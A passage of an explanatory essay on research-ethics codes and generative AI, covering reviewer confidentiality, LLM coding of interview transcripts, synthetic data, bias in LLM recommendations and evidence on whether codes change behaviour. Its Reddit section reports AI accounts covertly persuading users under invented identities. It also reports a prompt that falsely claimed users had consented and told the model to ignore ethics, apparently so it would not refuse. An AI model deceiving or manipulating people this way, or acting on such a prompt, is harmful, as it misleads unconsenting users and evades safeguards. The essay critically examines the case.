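The definition is useful because a reviewer can apply it in a few minutes by finding the training setting and reading the provider's retention terms. But it sets no maximum retention period, so thirty days and five years would both count as limits. It also doesn't cover whether the provider's staff can read the file. The consumer example is weaker than the definition, since opting out of training does not by itself shorten retention. A reviewer who can use such an account for ICML could break the ERC's confidentiality rule by using it for a grant proposal.

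ICML's organisers also admit, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), that they cannot realistically enforce the requirement to use privacy-compliant tools. They trust reviewers to follow it, much as conferences have always trusted reviewers to keep papers confidential. The comparison is fair, since a reviewer could always have emailed a manuscript to a friend. But a reviewer who forgets to change a chatbot's settings, unlike one who emails a manuscript, may not know they are sharing it.

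ICML took a better approach and let authors decide. They could require reviewers who used no LLMs, provided that any author who also reviewed for the conference was willing to do so without LLMs. The organisers surveyed 500 past reviewers, and about half of the 74 who replied said that as authors they would insist on this. With so few replies the figure is rough, and some may have worried more about the quality of AI-assisted reviews than about confidentiality. Even so, the survey gives little support for assuming that authors don't mind reviewers using LLMs.

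### A case: interviews with old consent forms

Suppose that in 2019 a sociologist at a university in the EU interviewed 40 nurses about bullying and told them in the consent form that "only the research team" would see the transcripts. The sociologist now wants to use an LLM to code the transcripts, which means labelling passages by theme, such as "fear of reporting" or "support from colleagues".

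Data protection law applies if anyone could identify the nurses. Removing their names may not prevent this. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for researchers applying to one of its ethics committees, treats a combination of specific traits as personal data if it fits only a few people. A story about the only male night supervisor on a children's ward could identify him to every colleague.

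The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for processing personal data. This can be consent, but a public university can often rely instead on its public task of doing research. For giving other people's data to an external AI system, the main text of the European Commission's May guidelines mentions only consent, and a footnote adds that other bases may exist. Readers who miss the footnote could think the law is stricter than it is. The GDPR also generally treats research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, if there are suitable safeguards. But if the university relied on consent as its legal basis in 2019, it may need to ask for consent again.

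An outside provider that handles the transcripts for the university also needs a contract governing what it does with them. The sociologist's personal chatbot subscription would normally not meet this requirement, even if the chatbot is set not to train on the transcripts.

**The ethics committee** can decide whether the old form covers the new analysis, and on what conditions. It might ask the sociologist to contact the nurses again, remove identifying details or use a local model. But it has to hear about the plan first. At Zurich, researchers can register a long project as a group application, and they need a new application for later changes only if an answer on the ethics checklist changes from "no" to "yes". They are responsible for noticing when that happens. If the checklist has no question about AI, switching from hand coding to an LLM might not change any answer.

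The codes answer some of the remaining questions. The sociologist must report the LLM as part of the method and remains responsible for its errors. Checking the model's coding matters because, as Bjelobaba and colleagues note, published evidence on the ethics of using generative AI for qualitative coding is still fragmentary. The sociologist could code a sample of transcripts by hand and report where the model's coding differed.

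None of these sources settles whether software counts as someone outside "the research team". The nurses probably wouldn't have objected to a word processor, but probably would have objected to a stranger reading their accounts. A model on the university's own computers is closer to the word processor, since nobody new can see the transcripts. An external service is harder to reconcile with the promise, even under a good contract, because another organisation then holds the transcripts. The sociologist should ask the nurses again before using one. If too many have moved away, the sociologist could keep the promise by using a local model or coding by hand, with some loss of speed or accuracy.

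New consent forms can avoid the problem. Zurich recommends letting participants decide separately what happens to material that can't be anonymised, such as video, with options ranging from immediate deletion to public showing. A form could offer similar choices for AI use: no AI, local models only, or approved outside services.

### When is generated data fabricated?

AI can produce whole datasets as well as analyse them. Fabrication requires passing invented data off as real, so the researcher's claim about where the data came from matters more than whether a computer generated them. Scientists have long used simulations without deceiving anyone. A useful test is to imagine every generated value labelled as generated. If the paper's claims would still be true, the researcher has not fabricated anything, although the evidence may be poor.

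**Synthetic data** pass this test in several ordinary uses. A team can write and test its analysis code on synthetic patient records before the real ones arrive, or publish a synthetic version of a confidential dataset so that others can try the methods. But synthetic data are not automatically anonymous, because a model that has memorised an unusual patient's record may reproduce it almost unchanged. Reporting synthetic patients as people the team treated is fabrication.

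**Simulated respondents** are a harder case. A researcher gives an LLM a profile, such as a 58-year-old farmer in Ohio who votes Republican, and asks it to answer a questionnaire as that person would. Repeating this with thousands of profiles produces data that look like survey results. The method is a cheap way to find confusing questions before surveying real people, and it is sensible if the model itself is the subject of the study. But the answers are weak evidence of what voters think unless the researcher compares them with those of real voters.

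A large sample does not help with this. For an evenly split question, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 randomly chosen voters and about 0.3 points with 100,000 simulated ones. The smaller figure describes only how precisely the researcher has measured the model's answers. If the model's answers for Ohio farmers are wrong, simulating more of them will not correct the error.

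A researcher may also collect AI-generated answers without knowing it, if paid participants use a chatbot to fill in the survey. That is honest error, not misconduct, but the dataset is still flawed.

**AI-cleaned data** comes closer to falsification, which depends on whether a change is justified. Correcting "Zürch" to "Zürich" is harmless, but filling in a missing blood pressure is riskier because an LLM's guess looks like a measurement once it is in the table. Statisticians often fill a gap several times with different plausible values so that the final result reflects the uncertainty, which a single guess hides. If researchers keep the original file and a record of every change, they can tell guesses from measurements and find out why an AI agent dropped certain patients.

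The European Commission says researchers should not use generative AI to "falsify, alter or manipulate original research data". Read literally, "alter" would forbid even correcting a spelling error. The phrase illustrates a general rule against fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, so the Commission presumably means unjustified alterations, but it does not say which alterations are justified.

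**Generated images** are acceptable as diagrams because readers won't mistake a drawing of a cell for a photograph. But when a generative tool sharpens a blurred microscope image, it may add structures that the microscope never recorded, which makes the image dangerous to use as evidence. *JAMA* bans AI-made clinical images except as part of a disclosed research method. This rule is sensible because it depends on what the image is for.

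NIH comes closest to a general rule with its warning about researchers who misstate the origin of AI-generated data, which covers undisclosed use. Neither this warning nor the Commission's footnote addresses papers that openly use simulated respondents to draw conclusions about real people. Reviewers have to judge the method of those papers, and they need to know how closely the simulated answers matched real ones.

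### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments. The researchers counted "deltas", the symbols users award to comments that change or seriously challenge their view. By this measure, the AI was three to six times more successful than human commenters, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), an interview with the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst.

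Nobody told the users that they were arguing with an AI or taking part in an experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful.

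They also put users' data into an AI system. A second model read people's posting histories and inferred their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the arguments could suit them better. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the researchers' instructions to the model, which falsely stated that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The researchers also told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy, presumably because they thought it might otherwise refuse.

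Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* that the forum experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The faculty's ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments were not legally binding. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed the recommendations.

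The forum's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised to investigate and to make its reviews stricter, including by coordinating with online communities before such experiments.

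Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers' defence has some force, since people who know they are talking to an AI may react differently, and covert persuasion by AI is a real danger worth studying. But that defence only explains why they didn't tell the users. They could have asked the moderators without spoiling the result, and a moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first.

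### Which rules applied

Reddit's own rules covered the experiment most directly, but its main sanction was to ban accounts that the researchers no longer needed.

Swiss law probably left the ethical review to the university. According to the University of Zurich, Switzerland's Human Research Act covers research on disease and on the structure and function of the human body, which requires an application to the cantonal ethics committee. Studies that collect only behavioural data usually fall outside the Act and go to the faculty's committee, which could only advise in this case.

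The university's guidance of September 2025 would have ruled out much of what happened, although the researchers may have worked under different wording a year earlier. It requires participants in online studies to agree actively, for example by clicking on a statement. Researchers who deceive participants must explain the deception as soon as data collection ends. After covert data collection, researchers also need each person's written consent to use the data.

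The AI clauses in research codes would have added little in the Zurich case. ALLEA's clauses on openness about AI mainly concern methods, publications and reviews. The Zurich researchers described their use of AI to readers in a draft paper, but they deceived their participants. The European Commission's 2026 advice to tell outside contacts about AI use is mainly about meetings, though it would make sense to apply it to someone arguing with a bot.

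The profiling raised a separate problem because an AI system can infer a user's ethnicity and political opinions from posts that state neither. European data protection law gives extra protection to both kinds of information. People who accept that strangers can read their comments may not expect anyone to compile years of them into a profile.

### Are ethics committees equipped for this?

The Zurich committee saw that the study was difficult, and its advice on consent and platform rules would have prevented most of the harm if the researchers had followed it. But the committee could not require them to, and it apparently had no way to check whether they had.

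Foreseeing what an AI will write is harder. Hurst told Horizons that a study without consent should pose no more risk than daily life, be impossible to do another way, and be likely to produce knowledge that justifies the intrusion. Afterwards, participants should receive an explanation and a chance to withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils. The AI's fake trauma therapist persona would probably have put the study outside the low-risk category, but Hurst admitted that a committee might not have predicted it.

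Committees could address this by reviewing a study again after it starts. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report from the British Ada Lovelace Institute based on a literature review, workshops with 42 people and eight interviews, found that committees traditionally assess a project once, before it begins. It recommended several stages of review for high-risk work. At Zurich, a committee that read the first 50 comments might well have found the invented identities. The report was about research in AI and data science, and it predates most use of chatbots in research, but its other findings apply here too. Committee members are often unpaid volunteers with little training in AI, and they work from principles that grew out of medical research on individual patients. Those principles are poorly suited to judging harm to a forum whose members may no longer trust that they are talking to people.

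Much research on online communities may never reach an ethics committee. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of Reddit studies mentioned an ethics board or something similar, though some of the others may have had approval without saying so. Many guidelines exempt public data from review. That made more sense when researchers had to read the posts themselves, but an LLM can now profile thousands of authors in an afternoon. Even approved studies can cause harm. The same article describes researchers who had approval but retracted their paper after it distressed the community they had studied.

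Researchers can also decide for themselves that no review is needed. The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) asks the person responsible for a study to complete a checklist and then decide whether to apply to the ethics committee. This spares the committee from reviewing many harmless questionnaires, but it relies on the judgement of someone with a strong interest in starting the study.

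Journals could catch some of what committees miss by refusing papers that lack proper ethics review, but many are not set up to do so. The University of Cambridge's *From Compliance to Conversation* cites a 2024 study which found that 54% of the journals it examined had no explicit requirements for reporting on ethics.

Committees can use existing standards for online research. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research pointed to existing guides, including one from the Association of Internet Researchers. The University of Zurich promised to coordinate with online communities, but its guidance from September 2025, five months later, mentions neither AI nor consulting those communities. The university may have put the new procedure in another document, but a researcher planning a similar experiment would not learn from this guidance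 that they need to tell the moderators first.

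## What do the codes ask researchers to do about bias?

Most research codes warn that AI output may be biased, but few tell researchers what to measure, what to report or when to stop using a tool. Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "bias" for four different problems:

| Problem | Example | Who can do most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed output | A model prefers papers from famous venues to equally relevant ones | The researcher using the tool |
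| Narrowing | Researchers across a field drift towards the topics and phrasing that AI handles well | Funders and journals |
| Unequal access | A laboratory cannot afford the best models | Universities, funders and AI companies |
| Unequal treatment of authors | A detector wrongly flags people who write in a second language | Journals and universities |

In the codes, "bias" mostly refers to skewed output, the only one of the four kinds that a researcher can do much about alone.

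### Skewed output

An LLM that helps someone find papers may judge them partly by their prestige. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*. They gave eight LLMs 250 research questions in computer science, each with ten papers to choose from. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue and authors, along with the authors' affiliations and citation records. The researchers then swapped everything except the titles and abstracts between high- and low-prestige papers.

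After the swap, the models changed 39.2% of their recommendations. The rate was 22% to 27% for the three most capable models tested (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash), which all now have successors. Some of the changes may be random, because the models ran on default settings and can answer the same question differently each time. But randomness would not explain why the most prestigious papers' share of recommendations fell from 52.1% to 32.5% once they lost their prestigious details.

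Telling the models to ignore prestige only partly worked. The strongest instruction cut the share of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%, but it cut mentions of prestige in the models' explanations much further, from 31.6% to 7.6%. A researcher who checked only the explanations would think the problem was nearly solved. Deleting the names, venues and citation counts before giving the papers to the model should work better.

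A similar skew appears when models supply references themselves. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real papers ten models cited had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, in fields where the median is between 50 and 100. Some of this skew is reasonable, since an introduction ought to cite well-known work, but a literature search that relies only on these references will miss newer and less famous studies.

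Models can also describe groups of people differently. *Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), a small exploratory study from South Africa, examined stories that four chatbots wrote about characters whose names suggested a race and gender. The stories tended to give the women rich inner lives and to show the men making plans. A psychologist who used such stories as experimental material could introduce a stereotype into the study without noticing.

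### Narrowing across a field

Evidence that AI narrows science is mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched 41.3 million natural-science papers for those that used AI methods. They mapped papers in a mathematical space where similar ones lie close together, and found that papers using AI covered 4.63% less of that space than the others. They also found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. However, most of the AI papers used older kinds of machine learning, and the results for generative AI are preliminary. The AI papers may also look alike only because they share a method.

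Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found little sign that whole disciplines were narrowing. They compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers drawn from 2.5 million full texts published between 2015 and 2025. Topic diversity held steady in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began well before ChatGPT. In the health and life sciences it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but much of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases of the kind found in licensing and contribution statements. The papers' format had become more uniform to a greater extent than their topics had.

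Both studies can be right. Papers using AI methods made up only 0.75% of Hao and colleagues' collection, so a narrowing among them would barely change a discipline's average.

Writing style has changed more visibly. Of 14,484 common words that Bekkerman and colleagues tracked, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore", while 199 declined, including "good". They found no significant change in how varied the vocabulary was, but *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found less varied vocabulary in computational linguistics papers after ChatGPT's release. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 880,000 texts of many kinds, which found that LLMs made writing more uniform but left the core content the same.

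### Access to tools and treatment of authors

Hao and colleagues also give some idea of what researchers without AI might lose. Scientists who used AI methods published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt AI sooner, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference.

Cost does not seem to have kept researchers in poorer countries from using AI to write. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites Khan and colleagues' analysis of more than 230,000 articles, which found that authors from the Global South took up AI writing tools more than Western authors did. Western authors still gained more citations. Rich universities provide data, computing power and contacts that a cheap chatbot cannot, even if it can correct a paper's English.

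A journal can treat authors unequally even when it applies the same rule to everyone. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to identify LLM-assisted papers among 69,209 in health informatics. Compared with other recent papers, these more often had first authors working outside English-speaking countries. A reviewer who marked down every AI-assisted paper by the same amount would therefore penalise such authors more often. The classifier may have exaggerated the difference if it sometimes misclassified second-language writing as AI-generated, as critics suspect AI-text detectors do.

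### What the clauses say

The European Commission's May 2026 guidelines go further on bias than most codes. They explain that a model may reproduce biases in its training data or tailor its answers to what the user seems to believe. For example, someone who asks why a treatment works may get a less balanced answer than someone who asks whether it does. The Commission tells researchers to disclose or discuss "possible biases in the generated content, as well as possible mitigation measures".

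A researcher could satisfy that clause by writing that LLMs may be biased and that the authors reviewed the output. The Commission does not specify a test, which groups to compare or a level of error at which a researcher should stop. It does advise reviewers against substantial AI use, partly because avoiding these tools "eliminates the potential risks of unfair treatment or assessment" that come from the tools' limitations. Avoiding AI does not remove the reviewers' own biases, though. Jinadu and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which human reviewers also favoured prestige.

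Other documents offer less guidance on bias. The ICMJE gives a general instruction to review AI output but does not explain how to check it for bias. According to Uttley's summary, British institutions warn that models "may inherit and amplify societal biases from training data". Uttley says "bias auditing" of AI-assisted research still needs study, and found that the universities rarely considered how AI tools might affect researchers with different languages and backgrounds. Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *From policing authors to stewarding science*, reviewed the AI policies of 11 medical journals and also named fairness to researchers and reviewers around the world as a gap.

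One explanation for the vagueness, given by Lin (2025) in *Beyond principlism*, is that "fairness" has several meanings and statistical measures of it often conflict, so a principle that everyone accepts may not tell anyone what to do. For high-stakes uses, Lin recommends checking AI output against an independent standard or testing it empirically. A code written for both historians and epidemiologists can hardly prescribe one test, but it could require researchers to choose a test that suits their work and report the result.

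### Checklists that ask for numbers

Medical researchers already have something like this for prediction models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of a stroke within ten years. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item reporting checklist published in 2024, asks researchers to report how well a model performs, with confidence intervals, including for key groups such as those defined by sex or ethnicity. It also asks them to describe anything they did to make the model fair, and why. TRIPOD+AI sets no minimum for performance, so a team can report that its model works badly for older women and still comply. But readers will know about the problem, and a hospital can decide not to use the model for those patients.

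Checklists for generative AI do not necessarily include this feature. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, GAMER, a reporting guideline for generative AI in medical research, covers the tool's specifications, the prompts, the tool's role, verification of the content, and data privacy. The list does not include a comparison of errors between groups, although a team could report one under verification.

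### An example: screening abstracts

A systematic review tries to find every study relevant to a question, using search terms and selection criteria set in advance. The search may return thousands of abstracts, most of them irrelevant, and an LLM can sort them quickly. If the LLM excludes relevant studies from some countries or in some languages more often than others, the review's conclusions may not hold for the people those studies covered.

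Suppose a team has 10,000 abstracts and wants to know whether the LLM treats papers in English and papers in other languages alike. People read everything the LLM kept, as they would in any review. They also check a random sample of what it excluded, without knowing what the LLM decided. The results (invented for this example) might look like this:

| | Papers in English | Papers in other languages |
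|---|---|---|
| Abstracts screened | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Kept by the LLM | 800 | 200 |
| Relevant studies among those kept | 400 | 60 |
| Excluded by the LLM | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Excluded abstracts that people checked | 1,200 | 600 |
| Relevant studies among those checked | 4 | 5 |
| Estimated relevant studies excluded | 24 | 15 |
| **Estimated share of relevant studies excluded** | **5.7%** | **20%** |

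The team makes its estimates by scaling up from the sample. For English, finding 4 relevant studies in 1,200 checked abstracts suggests 24 in all 7,200. The LLM therefore missed an estimated 24 of 424 relevant studies (400 + 24), or 5.7%. For other languages, 5 in 600 suggests 15 in 1,800, so the LLM missed an estimated 15 of 75 relevant studies, or 20%.

If the team had used excluded abstracts as the denominator and reported the share that were relevant, the figures would have been 0.3% and 0.8%, and both would have looked excellent. Nearly all abstracts in a search like this are irrelevant, so even a poor screening tool will be right about most of those it rejects.

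The example also shows the conflict that Lin describes. The LLM kept exactly 10% of the abstracts in each group, so it treated them equally by one common measure of fairness. By another measure, the share of relevant studies it missed, it did more than three times worse on papers in other languages. The second measure suits a systematic review better because the aim is to find all the relevant studies, and someone can discard an irrelevant abstract in a few minutes.

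The estimates are rough because the samples contain so few errors. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 13% for English and from about 8% to 37% for the other languages, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than estimated. The simplest remedy is for people to read the remaining 1,200 excluded abstracts in the smaller group. At 30 seconds each, this would take ten hours, and it would recover the missing studies as well as measure the problem.

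The same calculation works for regions, though language and region overlap. Some groups will be too small to give a useful figure. To find out why the LLM errs, the team could use Jinadu and colleagues' method and change only the journal or country attached to an abstract. If the decision stays the same, the cause is probably in the abstract itself, perhaps a poor translation. Lin also argues for comparing AI with the available alternatives, and a tired human screener might miss as many of these studies.

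A useful report of all this would fit in a paragraph and a small table. It would contain:

- the model, its version, the prompt and the information it saw about each paper;
- how the team drew the sample, who checked it, and whether they knew the LLM's decisions;
- the counts for each group and the estimated share of relevant studies missed, with confidence intervals;
- the limit the team set before screening, such as handing a group over to human screeners if the estimate exceeds 10%;
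- what the team did when a group exceeded the limit, and whether the recovered studies changed the review's conclusions.

None of the bias clauses above requires any of these items. The sentence "the LLM may be biased against non-English research" would satisfy most of those clauses, but readers would not learn from it that the review had lost a fifth of that research.

### Is it fairer to allow AI help with English?

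The argument for allowing researchers to use LLMs for editing and translation is that it could reduce an existing inequality. English dominates biomedical publishing, and as Feng and colleagues point out, researchers outside English-speaking countries often bear extra costs for editing and translation. An LLM offers similar help on demand, for little or no money. The European Commission's October 2026 guidelines list support for non-native speakers among the positive uses of generative AI.

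One objection to AI language help is that it solves too little. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, AI lowers the language barrier but reinforces others, because it favours topics with abundant data. A sociologist studying informal work in a small town in Malawi can now write fluent English but still has no large dataset to analyse. Funders therefore have good reason to support such work directly, but the lack of data is a weak reason to withhold language help from the sociologist.

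Feng and colleagues raise a different worry, that researchers with better AI tools may produce papers faster and pull further ahead. The Commission also mentions access fees as a risk. Banning AI editing would not restore equality, because well-funded laboratories could still pay human editors. Giving more researchers access to good tools would do more to narrow the gap.

Editing with a model can also make a paper less accurate, because authors who need the most help with English may be the least able to notice when the model has strengthened a claim. They can ask a colleague to compare the edited text with the original, or have a different model translate the English back into their own language. Human editors sometimes change the meaning too, so their edits are also worth checking.

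Disclosure rules can put researchers who use AI for translation at a disadvantage. Suppose two chemists have equally good results, but one writes the paper in English unaided and the other drafts it in Portuguese and has an LLM translate it. Under a rule that covers any use of AI, only the second has something to disclose. The disclosure takes a minute to write, but it might lead reviewers to think less of the paper.

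The usual reply is that readers need to know because a translation error could affect any sentence. That argument is fair for translating a whole paper but weak for correcting articles and prepositions. The Commission's exemption for basic editorial support partly reflects this distinction, but its May guidelines do not specify whether translating an entire paper qualifies.

Making every author fill in the same form would not remove the disadvantage either, because the two chemists would still give different answers. Mohapatra and Pruthi's proposal to hide statements about language help during review would work better, though reviewers might still guess at such help from a name or an affiliation. The journal could publish the statements with the accepted paper so readers still see them. Before hiding the statements, it could measure any penalty by showing them to a random half of its reviewers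 and comparing the scores.

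## Do ethics codes change behaviour in general?

Professional codes of ethics are at least a century older than generative AI, and researchers have studied for decades whether such codes affect what people do. The results are mixed, partly because a code can work in several ways and most studies test only one or two.

Suppose a junior researcher is about to submit a paper, and the head of the department, who had no part in the study, expects to be listed as an author. A code could influence what happens by four routes:

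- **Informing:** the researcher may not know that this is improper, and learns it from the code.
- **Signalling a norm:** the researcher knows the rule but thinks everyone ignores it. The code is evidence that the profession disapproves, and something to point to when refusing.
- **Prompting:** the researcher accepts the rule but isn't thinking about it. A submission form that asks what each author did brings it to mind at the moment of choice.
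- **Threatening a sanction:** the researcher fears rejection or an investigation more than the head of department's annoyance.

A code of ethics can't inform people who already know what it says, and its threat of punishment won't deter anyone if nobody can detect a breach. A code that fails in one of these ways can still change behaviour in another.

### What people learn from codes

A code cannot inform researchers about practices it omits. In *Responsible research practices could be more strongly endorsed by Australian university codes*, Ong, Double and colleagues (2023) checked the codes of 25 universities against 19 questions about good and bad practice. The median code covered ten. All 25 required ethics approval and the declaration of conflicts of interest. None discouraged p-hacking (running analyses until one gives a statistically significant result) or inventing a hypothesis after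 seeing the results, so a researcher could follow the codes and still do both.

Readers may also understand the same clause differently. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices in the Netherlands Code* found that candidates interpreted the Dutch integrity code inconsistently, especially on what counts as plagiarism and which practices need ethics approval.

Universities often add training to their codes. *Interventions to prevent misconduct and promote integrity in research and publication* (Marusic, Wager and colleagues, 2016), a Cochrane systematic review, covers the evidence on training and other measures. The search, which ended in April 2015, found 31 controlled studies with 9,571 participants, most of them students. Twenty-one of the studies concerned plagiarism, and none dealt with fabrication or falsification, which do the most damage to the scientific record.

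The evidence, which Marusic and colleagues rated as very low quality, suggests that integrity training has some effect on attitudes but little or only a brief effect on knowledge. Practical exercises did better than explanation alone. In one randomised trial, students received a 30-minute presentation and handouts on plagiarism, and some also had to identify plagiarised passages as homework. The homework group made fewer citation mistakes in their term papers but scored no higher on a knowledge test, so the exercise seems to have improved a skill or habit more than knowledge of the rules.

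### The ACM experiment

Software development provides a more direct test of whether a code changes decisions. The ACM, the computing society, describes its code as "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code's effect on the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

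The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The experimenters told a randomly chosen group (29 students and 49 professionals) that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version of the code with a link to the full text. They told the rest (34 students and 56 professionals) only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the culture.

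Everyone then read 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma, and chose one of two actions or "unsure". The experimenters based seven on questions from a programmers' forum and adapted four from an earlier study of business ethics. In one, a developer could take company data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test.

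McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among either students or professionals. They did not report effect sizes, but their published counts give the following percentages. Each is the share of people who chose the first of the two actions, which was not always the less ethical one.

| Vignette | Students, code | Students, no code | Professionals, code | Professionals, no code |
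|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility to report | 79% | 68% | 71% | 59% |
| Collecting user data | 28% | 44% | 31% | 39% |
| Intellectual property | 45% | 47% | 71% | 50% |
| Taking company data home | 0% | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| Code quality | 66% | 68% | 65% | 54% |
| Honesty to a customer | 41% | 38% | 51% | 48% |
| Managing staff and time | 17% | 9% | 22% | 29% |
| Software that cheats a test | 17% | 21% | 43% | 38% |
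| Business vignette 2 | 34% | 29% | 35% | 20% |
| Business vignette 4 | 69% | 56% | 63% | 61% |
| Business vignette 6 | 48% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

The median gap was about 5 percentage points for students and 6 for professionals. The largest gap was 21 points, on intellectual property, but chance can easily produce one gap of that size among 22 comparisons.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. On a vignette that divided professionals evenly, the true gap had to be about 27 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the code had changed one decision in ten, the experiment would probably have missed it.

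Both groups heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the ACM code adds to a general reminder. It cannot show whether a company that never mentions ethics would benefit from adopting a code.

Knowing about a real case may have had more influence than the code. After the vignettes, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had said they would write the cheating software. The counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students (27%) had said they would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking decisions to well-known cases might work better than a code. But students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may be more cautious anyway.

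Choices in vignettes show what people think they would do, or are willing to say they would do. The participants faced no deadline, angry manager or risk of losing a job. People also tend to give survey answers that make them look good, although 42 of the 105 professionals apparently said they would write the cheating software. If reading a code doesn't change a hypothetical answer, information alone seems unlikely to change a decision that carries personal risk. But the imaginary company could not punish anyone, so the experiment did not test the effect of sanctions. It also could not show whether a code helps an employee who already wants to refuse an order and needs a document to cite.

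Earlier experiments had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own study on one of those two, Cleek and Leonard's 1998 study of business students.

### Policies and questionable practices among researchers

For research itself, the largest body of evidence is a survey. In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, Brooker and Allum (2024) analysed the 2021 answers of 39,699 researchers at 7,666 organisations in 34 countries, mostly in Europe. The researchers reported how often they had engaged in eight questionable practices over the previous three years, including naming authors who had contributed too little, leaving out findings that contradicted their theories,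 and reviewing manuscripts carelessly.

Brooker and Allum used a multi-level model, which separates differences between individuals from differences between their organisations and countries. They measured each factor's association with questionable practices while holding the others constant. The table gives the main results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the researchers' scores varied. A negative number means the factor is associated with fewer questionable practices.

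| Factor | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Humanities, compared with natural sciences | −0.29 |
| Industry, compared with academia | +0.21 |
| Retired, compared with early-career | −0.17 |
| Commitment to scientific norms (per standard deviation) | −0.15 |
| Collegial workplace without harmful pressure (per standard deviation) | −0.10 |
| No written integrity statement, compared with knowing of one | +0.10 |
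| Temporary contract, compared with permanent | +0.06 |
| Good procedures for handling breaches (per standard deviation) | −0.05 |
| Women, compared with men | −0.04 |
| Not knowing whether a statement exists, compared with knowing of one | +0.03 |
| Integrity training available to all (per standard deviation) | −0.01 |

Researchers who believed more strongly in scientific norms, ideals such as sharing findings openly and considering all new evidence, reported fewer questionable practices. This association was larger than those for training or procedures.

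Awareness of an institutional policy weakly predicted behaviour. Researchers who said their institution had no integrity statement scored 0.10 standard deviations higher than those who knew of one. If scores followed a bell curve, that difference would move a typical researcher from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Those who didn't know whether a statement existed scored only 0.03 higher. The estimate for training was close enough to zero that it could easily be chance, though respondents reported only whether training was available, not whether they had taken it.

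Even these small associations may not be effects of the policies. Conscientious researchers are probably more likely to look up their institution's policy, and people who know the rules may be less willing to admit breaking them.

Differences between organisations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in questionable practices, and differences between countries for under 2%. Brooker and Allum conclude that individual differences and pressures across the whole research system, such as the need to publish, matter more than the local institution. This gives little reason to expect that a better university code would transform behaviour, but it doesn't show that codes are useless. If most institutions have similar codes, those codes could be helping everywhere without creating differences between institutions.

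### Why researchers set codes aside

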